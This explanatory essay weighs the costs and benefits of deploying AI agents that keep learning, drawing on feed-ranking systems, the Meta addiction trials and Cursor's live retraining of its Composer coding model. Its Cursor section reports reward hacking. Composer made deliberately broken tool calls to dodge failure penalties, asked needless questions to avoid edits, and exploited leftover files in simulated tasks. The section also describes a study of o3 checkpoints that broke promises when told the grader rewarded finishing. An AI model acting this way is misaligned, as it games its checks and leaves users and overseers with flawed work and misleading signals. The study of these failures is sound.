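# Incentives for and against deploying AI agents that keep learning

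## What continual learning is and how a firm weighs it

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system that results from its use after release. Most AI models do not change this way. A developer trains a large language model, a program that produces text and computer code, by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. The developer then tests the model, releases it and leaves the weights unchanged until the next version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot that appears to remember its user is reading text stored separately from those weights.

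The difference matters more now that firms use autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with tools and little supervision. An agent that handles a company's paperwork for a year meets the same suppliers, exceptions and traps many times. A human clerk would get better at the job. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* observes that a deployed AI system is often no better on day 500 than on day one, because someone patches each failure and the lesson isn't applied to anything else. An agent that did learn would be worth more to its users. It would also become less like the system its developer tested, and somebody would have to pay for running it, checking it and correcting its mistakes.

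### What can change in a working agent

In a series of 2026 essays that includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and co-authors call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. An agent either meets this condition or doesn't, but continual learners vary in how effective they are. An effective one updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and skills efficiently from those updates, and keeps the abilities it already had.

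Suppose a building company uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order, books it and asks a clerk when something does not fit. One supplier bills for delivery two weeks after billing for the goods. The agent mistakes the second invoice for a duplicate and rejects it, and the clerk corrects the error. That correction could be stored in five places.

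The nearest place to keep the correction is the context window, the text the model can see while it works. The agent will handle the next delivery invoice properly for as long as the conversation continues, but a new session starts without the correction unless something carries the text forward. A memory bank lasts longer. The agent writes "this supplier bills delivery separately" to a file and looks it up whenever the supplier's name appears. The lesson could also go into the scaffold, the ordinary software that decides when to call the model and what to do with its answers. A new step in the scaffold would look for an unpaid delivery charge before the agent rejects anything. Or the agent could write itself a reusable tool, such as a short script that pairs delivery invoices with goods invoices. Finally, the developer could change the model's weights by training it on this correction together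 with thousands of others, until it handles split billing without a reminder.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on office work, puts all of this into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the agent's weights, s is everything the agent retains outside them, e is the experience available at step n, and U is the procedure that updates the agent from experience. If the weights stay fixed, θₙ₊₁ equals θₙ and only s changes. Of the five routes, only training changes the weights.

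An agent can learn by keeping notes or by having its weights updated. Notes, including instructions and saved procedures, are comparatively cheap, and a person can inspect and remove them, as Gradient Flow points out. But the agent has to find the right note and apply it correctly each time, and the firm pays for the model to reread it. Training the weights removes the need for a note, though the firm then has to work out how to maintain data quality, protect privacy, prevent sabotage through false feedback, and restore an earlier version. Researchers still dispute whether notes alone can teach an agent a whole job.

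Updates also differ in whether people can read them, which often goes along with where they are stored. A sentence in a memory file is readable and a shift in a million weights generally is not, but some memory systems store patterns of the model's internal activity, which are outside the weights and still not plain text. When updates are readable, a reviewer can check what the agent kept rather than everything it was shown. Subramani and co-authors add a related property, how far updates can move the agent from the version its developer tested. The invoice agent with a misleading memory file is easy to restore, because deleting the file leaves the tested model. After months of retraining, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and lose the good lessons along with the bad.

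The correction about delivery charges could stay with the building company, or it could be shared with every customer of the same agent. Sharing makes each lesson more valuable, because one clerk's correction can help a thousand firms. But it spreads wrong lessons just as widely, and it may reveal one firm's business practices to its competitors. Agents already share on a small scale, since several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work on one task from a common file of instructions.

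### Catastrophic forgetting

The oldest technical obstacle to learning by weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material. A neural network uses the same weights for different skills, so training it to read invoices better can make it worse at drafting letters or following safety rules. Researchers described the effect in small networks in 1989, and it persists in large language models.

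Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training material in with the new, or by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. They can also freeze the main model and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Transformer notes that adapters suit modest adjustments but cope badly with large changes of skill. Besides losing skills, a model could forget its training to refuse harmful requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that this training is held in the same weights as everything else, with no barrier around it.

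How much a model forgets depends on the method and on the kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) showed this by comparing eight methods on one small open model, Qwen3-8B. The model went through a series of stages, and after each one the researchers tested it on all the stages, past and future. They then calculated "backward transfer", which is the model's accuracy on an earlier stage at the end of the series minus its accuracy on that stage just after learning it, averaged over the earlier stages. An agent that scored 80% on invoices after learning them, and 60% after moving on to contracts, would have a backward transfer of −20 points.

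In one series of tests, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's standing instructions without changing its weights, raised finance accuracy by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain vanished once the biology stage began. A model can therefore lose earlier gains even when they are stored as written instructions, because the instructions have limited room and an optimiser given only recent mistakes will overwrite older advice. Only SDFT, which trains the weights but holds the model close to its own earlier answers, finished with all three scores at or above their starting points.

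The methods ranked differently when the facts they were tested on changed over time. The researchers took monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, separated changed facts from unchanged ones, and scored answers from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 by the last stage, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT had been steady in the first series, but here its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), did best among the methods that change weights, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward was mostly noise.

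The experiment closest to the invoice agent used chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the agent's earlier actions. A written playbook of lessons raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the small model on a stronger agent's successful work raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%, though its rate on ten-step chains was only 6.7%. These models are small by commercial standards, and the methods may well rank differently in larger ones. The dependence on the type of change seems more likely to hold, because it follows from what each method preserves.

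### How much agents gain from experience

An agent can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything, since a capable model may do well from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. The difference between the two scores is the gain from learning, which the benchmark reports as a share of the improvement that was still possible. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels, and a good learner needs fewer queries as it works out what the labels mean. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes outdated.

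The best system was also the simplest kind. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context window, and it captured 25.4% of the possible improvement at an average cost of $30.40 per run. A more elaborate system that maintained a playbook captured 8.6% and cost $62.80. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model that also had its full history in context, captured 16.4% for $7.60. A common failure was that agents formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite contrary feedback. Asawa and colleagues did not test learning by updating a model's weights, so their results are little evidence of whether training would have done better.

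Researchers have built several more such tests in the past year, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists examples that range from coding to forecasting world events. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is among the largest. More than 50 professionals in fields such as finance, law and healthcare wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels that an agent has to pass in order. All the models had fixed weights and learned through notes. The best combination, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback after a failure, with one chance to revise, added 5.3 percentage points for the median system. The pass rate reflects general skill as well as learning, so it measures the value of experience less well than the gain figure does. It does suggest that an agent left to work through a series of office assignments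 will still get stuck often.

### What is on the market

As of December 2026, learning by notes is an ordinary product feature. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code records users' preferences and feedback in an "auto memory". The startup in the title, First Person Labs, is betting that models can become more personal still. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business.

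Some firms also update weights frequently, but in narrow products with plentiful feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on its users' work. The newest large entrant, Noeri, raised $110 million in November 2026 (Wheatley 2026, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*). Its product is a few weeks old. According to its sales page, *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri offers companies specialised AIs that learn from tasks, failures and corrections and that upgrade their own tools and models.

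Gradient Flow expects weight updates to be adopted first where work is frequent, valuable and easy to judge. Coding and customer support are easy to judge because code either passes its tests or fails, and a complaint is either resolved or goes to a supervisor. The invoice agent would be a reasonable candidate, since the clerk's corrections show fairly clearly what it got wrong.

### The decision rule

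A firm can set the case for a learning agent against the case for the same agent with learning switched off. Each term below counts only the difference between the two:

**net gain = tasks × added value per task − serving cost − testing cost − (chance of harm × loss × share of the loss the firm bears)**

The added value is what the agent's experience contributes: fewer errors, less of the clerk's time, or work that a cheaper model can now do. It corresponds to the gain that Asawa and colleagues measured, expressed in money. For many firms it begins with maintenance, because an agent that retains what it learned from a failure saves the cost of fixing it again.

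Serving cost is the extra expense of running the agent. Notes add to it because the model has to read more text in every session. Separate weights for each customer also add to it, because they make batching harder. Batching means serving many customers' requests at once from the same loaded weights, which keeps a supplier's costs down.

Testing costs rise with the number of versions. Subramani and co-authors argue that months of accumulated memories are hard to imitate in a test before release, and that testing at regular intervals during use would be very expensive. A developer can save money by releasing updates less often, but the agent then learns more slowly.

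In this example, which uses invented figures, the building company expects 10,000 invoices in a year and thinks learning will add $2 of value to each, or $20,000 in total. Serving costs $6,000 and testing costs $5,000. There is a 1% chance that the agent learns something badly wrong and causes a loss of $500,000, so the expected loss is $5,000. If the company bears all of that loss, $4,000 remains, so learning is worth having. The table varies two of the terms, and its last column subtracts the whole expected loss, regardless of who bears it.

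| Invented case | Serving cost | Expected loss the firm bears | Net gain to the firm | Net gain counting the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $6,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Serving cost doubles | $12,000 | $5,000 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Firm bears a fifth of the loss | $6,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Both changes together | $12,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | −$2,000 |

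When serving costs double, the firm drops the learning agent, even though the agent is as useful and as safe as before. When the firm bears only a fifth of the loss, its gain rises to $8,000, so it has more reason to deploy the agent than society does. At the starting costs, society still benefits, because learning is worth $4,000 after the full loss is counted. In the last row, however, the firm gains $2,000 by deploying the agent, but society as a whole loses $2,000. A firm that bears less of the loss also accepts more risk. At the starting costs, a firm that bears the whole loss stops at a 1.8% chance of harm, while one that bears a fifth of it continues up to 9%.

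The cost of testing can also make the project unprofitable. Suppose the $5,000 pays for four rounds of tests at $1,250 each. Monthly rounds would cost $15,000 a year and turn the original gain of $4,000 into a loss of $6,000. To avoid that loss, the more frequent updates would have to add at least 60 cents of value per invoice or reduce the risk.

The rule counts only the benefits of learning that the firm itself can capture, so if customers or other firms also benefit, the firm may deploy less than society would wish. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $500,000 as equal to a certain bill of $5,000, but a small company that could not survive the loss has good reason to prefer the bill. Finally, it assumes that the chance of harm is known. Transformer reported that Yejin Choi, a computer scientist who wrote Noeri's vision statement with Carlos Guestrin, warned at Davos earlier in 2026 that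 safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. If she is right, the 1% applies only to the agent as first released, and the firm has to estimate the figure again after every update.

The costs and benefits are usually split between firms. The developer that builds the model may pay for most of the testing, while the deployer, here the building company, collects the added value, and contracts and courts divide any loss between them. A learning agent can therefore be profitable for one firm but not the other.

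## Feed ranking and advertising, where constant learning is already normal

Social media feeds, online shops and advertising networks have for years used models that keep learning from their users. These models estimate how likely a person is to click, watch or buy each candidate item, such as a video, product or advert, and the platform shows the highest-scoring items first. The models only produce scores, so they are not autonomous agents. But they count as continual learners because use after release changes their weights, and several platforms have published measurements of how much the learning helps.

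### From a click to a new version

Suppose a video app is choosing the next clip for a user. The ranking model scores a few hundred candidates, and the app shows the one with the highest score. The app records the model's inputs, such as the user's recent viewing and the clip's topic, and then records the user's response, such as watching for 40 seconds, tapping "like" or swiping away. Software pairs the two records to make a training example. Training shifts the weights slightly so that the model would have predicted this response better. The app then copies the new weights to the machines that answer users' requests, which use them for the next ranking.

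The user's behaviour supplies the reward signal, so the platform does not have to pay anyone to judge the results. The platform can either store examples and train on them later in bulk, which is called batch training, or train on each example soon after it arrives, which is called online training.

### ByteDance's Monolith

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, cut the time between user feedback and model updates to minutes. The reason was concept drift, which means that the patterns a model has learned go out of date. The paper observes that a viewer's interests may change within a minute, while language changes over centuries.

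Most of a model like this is a huge table with a row of numbers for every user and every item. Earlier systems saved memory by making some users or items share a row, so training on one person's clicks also changed the predictions for someone else. Monolith gives each user and item its own row. To limit the table's size, it ignores users and items that have appeared only a few times and deletes rows that have gone unused for a set period.

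This layout also keeps updates small. In any minute, users affect only a small share of the rows, and Monolith copies only those to the live machines. If 100,000 rows change, each with 1,024 numbers, the update is about 400 megabytes, while the whole model is several terabytes. The weights that all users share change more slowly, so Monolith copies them once a day, when traffic is lowest. A shopper may buy a product days after seeing it, so Monolith keeps a record on disk of what it showed and completes the training example when the purchase arrives.

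To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of advertising clicks from seven days. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two in order, varying how often they sent newly trained weights to the serving model. They compared it with a model that had only the batch training on the first five days. They scored the models by AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen advert that someone clicked above one that nobody clicked, so guessing would score 50%.

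| Time between updates | Online training | Batch training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

More frequent updates always helped, but with diminishing returns. Shortening the update interval from five hours to one added 0.12 points to the online score, and shortening it again to 30 minutes added 0.02. The gain was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where online training beat batch training by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues report this gain only as a percentage, without the underlying scores or the age of the batch model, so its size is hard to interpret.

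ByteDance gave up some reliability in exchange. Monolith spreads its weights over many machines, and when one fails, engineers restore its part from the latest checkpoint and lose whatever it had learned since. Liu and colleagues expected minute-by-minute updates to require frequent checkpoints, but found that one a day was enough. With 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, one fails about every ten days. If the service has 15 million daily users, each failure loses one day's feedback from 15,000 of them, and those users soon supply more. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the system learns something harmful and passes it to users within minutes.

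### Updating in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have since shortened the loop further. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes LiveUpdate, a system that trains a small adapter on the same machines that serve users, so new weights don't have to cross a network. This cut update overhead from more than 20 minutes to under a second. On production-scale data, accuracy was 0.04% to 0.24% higher than with systems that send only the changed weights.

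Daily updating is more common in published accounts of live platforms. Shopee, an online marketplace, updates the model behind its homepage search every day, and *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) reports a two-week trial of a new design there. One group of more than ten million users kept the existing model, which Shopee had been updating for over six months. A second group of the same size got the new design, which learned from the same daily data. In the second group, the value of goods sold per user rose by 1.75% and advertising revenue per user by 1.53%. The new design took two hours to train each day instead of one and needed twice as much memory for serving, but it did not make users wait longer for results.

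Models for both groups learned every day, so the trial measured the new design rather than the value of daily learning. The same is true of a trial in *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026), where an added component raised sales by 0.46% on another large platform. Constant learning is already standard on these platforms, so new designs have to work with it. Engineers had to build a way to update the added component every day before they could test it.

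### Why the incentives line up

Almost every term of the decision rule favours learning here. Feedback is plentiful. The trial of the added component used only 1% of a platform's traffic but covered millions of item views a day, while the building company's agent would handle 10,000 invoices in a year. Most of the feedback arrives within seconds. A mistake also does little harm, because a user just swipes past a dull clip. A wrongly rejected invoice, by contrast, can leave a supplier unpaid.

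The firm that pays for the learning also gets the gains, as higher revenue. *RankUp* (2026) reports on a better ranking model for adverts in Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat. AUC rose by at most 0.367%, but sales rose by between 2.21% and 4.81%, which the company expects to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. RankUp is a new model design, not a faster update schedule, but its AUC gain is about as large as the one Liu and colleagues got from online training in their replay. This suggests why a platform would pay for improvements that look tiny.

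Serving costs also stay low. Giving each company its own copy of a language model makes batching harder, but a single ranking model can personalize results for every user, because each user's history is stored in a few rows of a shared table or sent with the request. The streaming service Tubi retrains its ranking model daily and still batches requests. According to *TubiFM* (2026), 99% of requests finish within about 200 milliseconds, compared with 500 for the systems it competed against.

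Testing is easy because a platform can do it on its own users. It gives a random slice of them the new version, compares their behaviour with everyone else's, and withdraws the version if its metrics fall. Shopee also ran this test in reverse, switching its new design off for a week after release, and sales fell by 1.21% and advertising revenue by 1.50%. But such trials test a method of updating, not each set of weights it produces. A system that updates every minute goes through 1,440 versions a day, too many to run a two-week trial of each.

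These trials also detect only the harms they measure. Click rates and sales fall quickly if a new version is bad for business, but they may rise if it harms users in a way that keeps them on the app.

### The cost to users

A ranking model that trains on viewing time learns to promote whatever keeps people watching. Forty minutes of viewing produce the same record whether the viewer enjoyed them or had meant to go to sleep. Training therefore reinforces both kinds of viewing, and frequent updates would do so faster. If a new kind of clip started to keep teenagers up at night, the model could rank it higher before anyone at the company noticed it.

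Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what viewing time is meant to measure. If it stands in for satisfaction, a feed that keeps unhappy viewers watching raises the score without satisfying them. But a firm that sells advertising also sells attention, which viewing time measures quite well. Katharina Kopp argues in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that design which captures attention is "the business model working as intended". On that view, better measurement would not fix the problem. The loss falls on users, and the firm takes it into account only if a court, a regulator or public anger forces it to.

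### The American trials

Thousands of plaintiffs in the United States are now asking courts to do so. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs got around this protection by attacking design features such as autoplay and endless feeds. The dispute also covers ranking models. TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* lists recommendation algorithms among the features that 29 states accused Meta, in a 2023 suit, of building to maximise children's time on its apps.

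In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first individual case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

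The states' case went to trial in August and ended in its second week, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge quickly approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The states valued the settlement at up to $17 billion over ten years, and Meta at up to $18 billion. New Mexico did not join the settlement. A state judge there had already found that Meta contributed to a mental health crisis among young people and ordered it to pay $567 million, according to ABC7's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

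Other companies have avoided a verdict by paying to settle. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that a second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, ended during jury selection in early November when Snap settled. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both plaintiffs. The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

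The platforms deny that they designed their products to addict young people. Meta mainly argues that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can trace it to one app. Google adds that the case misunderstands YouTube, which it describes in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) as a streaming platform and not a social media site. One jury rejected these arguments based on one woman's history, and the appeal is still open. The settlements did not resolve whether the platforms caused harm. None of these cases has isolated the effect of constant learning, since autoplay and an endless feed would work in much the same way with a ranking model whose weights never changed.

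The remedies mostly don't restrict the learning. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and an end to visible "like" counts for users under 18, as well as an independent auditor. Parents can lift the daily limit and the overnight block. Only one listed term deals directly with ranking, by letting young users choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised. None of the listed terms forbids Meta to retrain its models on the behaviour of those who keep the ordinary feed.

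Kopp calculates that the payments equal about ten days of Meta's profit each year, which is too little to make the business of attracting attention unprofitable. The private suits could cost more. If 3,000 more plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $18 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* points out that people can keep suing until the products change.

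Competition makes it harder for one platform to hold back. Meta argues that teenagers who run out of time on one app move to another, which is plausible even though the argument serves Meta's interests. Part of the settlement therefore depends on Meta's rivals. Kovac, in *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, reports that about $5.3 billion falls due only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and match the payment. If they agree to such terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops from two hours to one.

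## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users' work

Cursor has used a similar loop to train an autonomous agent. Its Composer model works inside a code editor, where it reads files, runs commands and rewrites code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 26 March 2026) describes how the company trained the model on users' reactions and released a new version as often as every five hours. The reinforcement learning (RL) was "real-time" in that the trial and reward took place in customers' own projects. A bad edit can do far more harm than a dull clip, and a programmer's reaction does not always show whether the code was good.

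### From an edit to a new version

Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix the dates on a hotel's booking page. Composer edits the relevant files and runs the project's tests. The programmer may keep the change, undo it, or write back that the time zones are now wrong. The editor records this reaction, and Cursor's software converts it into a reward signal.

In each cycle, Cursor collected billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current checkpoint. It then adjusted all of the model's weights, not just an adapter, and ran the new checkpoint through automated tests, including CursorBench, its own set of coding tasks. If the tests found no significant loss of ability, the checkpoint went live and its sessions supplied the data for the next cycle. At full speed, this would produce almost five versions a day. Cursor served them through Auto, a setting that picks the model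 for the user, so a programmer's agent could change between morning and afternoon.

Before live training, Composer trains in simulation, on copies of software projects that come with a task and a way to check the answer. Jackson and colleagues observe that the computer is easy to simulate but the person using it is not. A second model can play the user, but Composer then learns from that model's predictions about people. A real programmer knows what a vague request meant and notices when the agent changes something it should have left alone. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, added in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and then use tricks that raise its score there. Live training avoids the mismatch between simulation and real use because the model learns in the setting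 where it is used.

Training on real users cannot replace training in simulation, though. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, called the live stage "the cherry on top". In simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and the training software can compare the good attempts with the bad ones, but a user's request gets only one attempt. If that attempt fails, it wastes the customer's time as well as computing time. Users would also abandon a poor model, leaving it without feedback, so Composer had to be good before it could learn this way.

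The cycle is short because the training data should be "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the model now in service. Reinforcement learning makes a model's better actions more likely and its worse ones less likely, so it needs examples of what the present model does. Suppose last week's version often confused American and European dates and this week's does not. Training on last week's complaints would target a mistake the model no longer makes and miss any new ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would also make it easier to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps. User feedback is noisy too, so each update needs a great many sessions.

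Training only on fresh data leaves expensive hardware idle. In simulation, Cursor can keep generating attempts while it trains on slightly outdated ones. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that live training was still "pretty inefficient", with processors idle for long periods.

### What the trials measured

Cursor first tried the method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion that a user accepted or rejected was a piece of feedback. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

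**0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25**

A suggestion's average reward is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so training teaches the model to show the first and withhold the second. The reward Cursor actually used also depended on the suggestion's size. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

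The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one, and rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. The gain was therefore fewer interruptions, which programmers value.

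Like Shopee, Cursor ran an A/B test, a live comparison between groups of users, for Composer. On Composer 1.5, edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score because they measure changes in real work. As in advertising, small improvements can be worth a lot of money. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reports that Cursor brought in $608 million in the seven weeks after SpaceX bought it in August. An improvement that raised revenue by 1% would have added about $6 million in that time.

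But Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting levels, the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. If 80% of edits persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the figure to just under 82%. It is also unclear how many updates produced the gains, so the test does not show whether the gains would keep growing over hundreds of versions or level off after a few.

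The largest improvement was in speed, which could come from shorter answers as well as better ones. The other two measures are based on the same kind of user reactions that Composer trained on. An edit may persist because it is right or because nobody checked it, and complaints may fall because some users have given up.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking is a particular problem in live training because the reward depends on all the software between the user's keyboard and the training run, and the model can be rewarded for exploiting a flaw in any part of it. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

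The first involved the tool calls Composer makes to act, for example to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

Suppose success earns one point, failure loses one, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. Attempting the task with valid calls is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, while a broken call is worth zero. Composer could have developed the habit of making broken calls without planning to. Each failure made valid calls on hard tasks less likely, but no example made broken calls less likely, so the share of broken calls grew. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

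In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer could lose points for a risky edit but not for asking a question, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request.

Some of these questions are useful. For example, Cursor wants the agent to ask which date format the hotel uses if the request doesn't specify it. But the reward kept encouraging Composer to ask questions instead of editing, however rarely it edited, and its editing rate would have collapsed if Cursor had not intervened. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

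Tab's reward also gives zero for making no suggestion. This works for Tab because the programmer can just keep typing. But if someone asks an agent to repair a booking page and it responds with a needless question, the page is still broken. An agent trained with the same reward would not be penalized for this, so it can learn to avoid the work.

### Harms that users do not notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, but a programmer trying to finish a job can see that it isn't done. Each attempt to cheat therefore alerts the developers to a problem.

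This is plausible for broken calls and needless questions, which users can see. But Cursor caught the questions through its own monitoring, and users' reactions had not stopped the habit from growing. Monitoring can catch cheating in simulation too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. Cursor's monitoring tools found that the agent had used a leftover cache file to work out what a deleted function looked like in one task, and had taken apart compiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface in another.

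The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state. Suppose Composer's repair shows the right dates on the booking page but also lets any visitor read other guests' reservations by changing a number in the web address. The tests pass, the programmer keeps the edit, and training counts it as a success. If shortcuts like this save time, further training will make them more common.

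Someone may discover the leak three months later. At five hours per version, Cursor would have released about 430 more versions by then. The guests bear much of the loss, and they never had a chance to give feedback.

The danger grows if training teaches a model to do whatever it thinks its scorer favours. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capability and included no safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. Some copies were trained on documents claiming that the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Others were trained on documents that swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave the models coding tasks that they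 could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards honesty | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint was honest when it had learned that honesty would be rewarded, and mostly dishonest otherwise. Across 14 coding evaluations with less important choices, such as which style of quotation marks to use, later checkpoints also tended to follow the grader's preference more, though the trend varied from test to test. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33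 for the ordinary version.

Composer's graders are largely its users. An agent that aims for their approval and one that aims for sound code will make the same edits wherever users can tell good code from bad. Neither the A/B test nor CursorBench could easily distinguish the two. They would make different edits in a case like the leaking booking page, where the flawed edit looks right to the person judging it.

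Højmark and colleagues studied automated graders and did not test Composer, so the comparison is limited. Their result still gives a developer reason to look for evidence beyond users' reactions, such as security reviews of code users accepted. Such reviews cost money and take longer than five hours, so they would raise the testing cost in the decision rule or slow the updates.

### Quick feedback and long tasks

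Coding still suits live training better than most office work does. Developers can train a model to a useful standard before release because public repositories hold an enormous number of real projects to practise on. After release, the model's users can usually read its output and undo it. Most of Composer's tasks were short enough that feedback on particular lines of code arrived within an hour of a suggested edit.

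The invoice agent would be harder to retrain this way. A clerk can correct a booking immediately, but the firm may not discover a wrongly rejected invoice until the supplier complains weeks later. By then the agent has handled hundreds of others, and the firm has to work out which decision caused the problem. If feedback is rare, late or hard to trace, each task adds less value, but the firm still pays for the updates and tests.

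Coding agents may lose some of this advantage as they improve. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before they return to the user. The user then judges a complete result, which is clearer evidence than a reaction to one edit, but Cursor gets fewer judgements to train on. And if a task takes eight hours while Cursor releases a new checkpoint every five, the user is judging a model that Cursor has already replaced. Cassano therefore expected Cursor to shorten the time between checkpoints while it tuned the method, then lengthen it again as tasks grew longer.

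It is also hard to tell from a single verdict on a long task which step went wrong, a problem researchers call credit assignment. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and one call to a nonexistent tool will hardly affect the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct individual steps. The training software inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This helps only with mistakes that somebody has already identified, so training still needs good verdicts on the whole task.

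### Why Cursor wanted its own model

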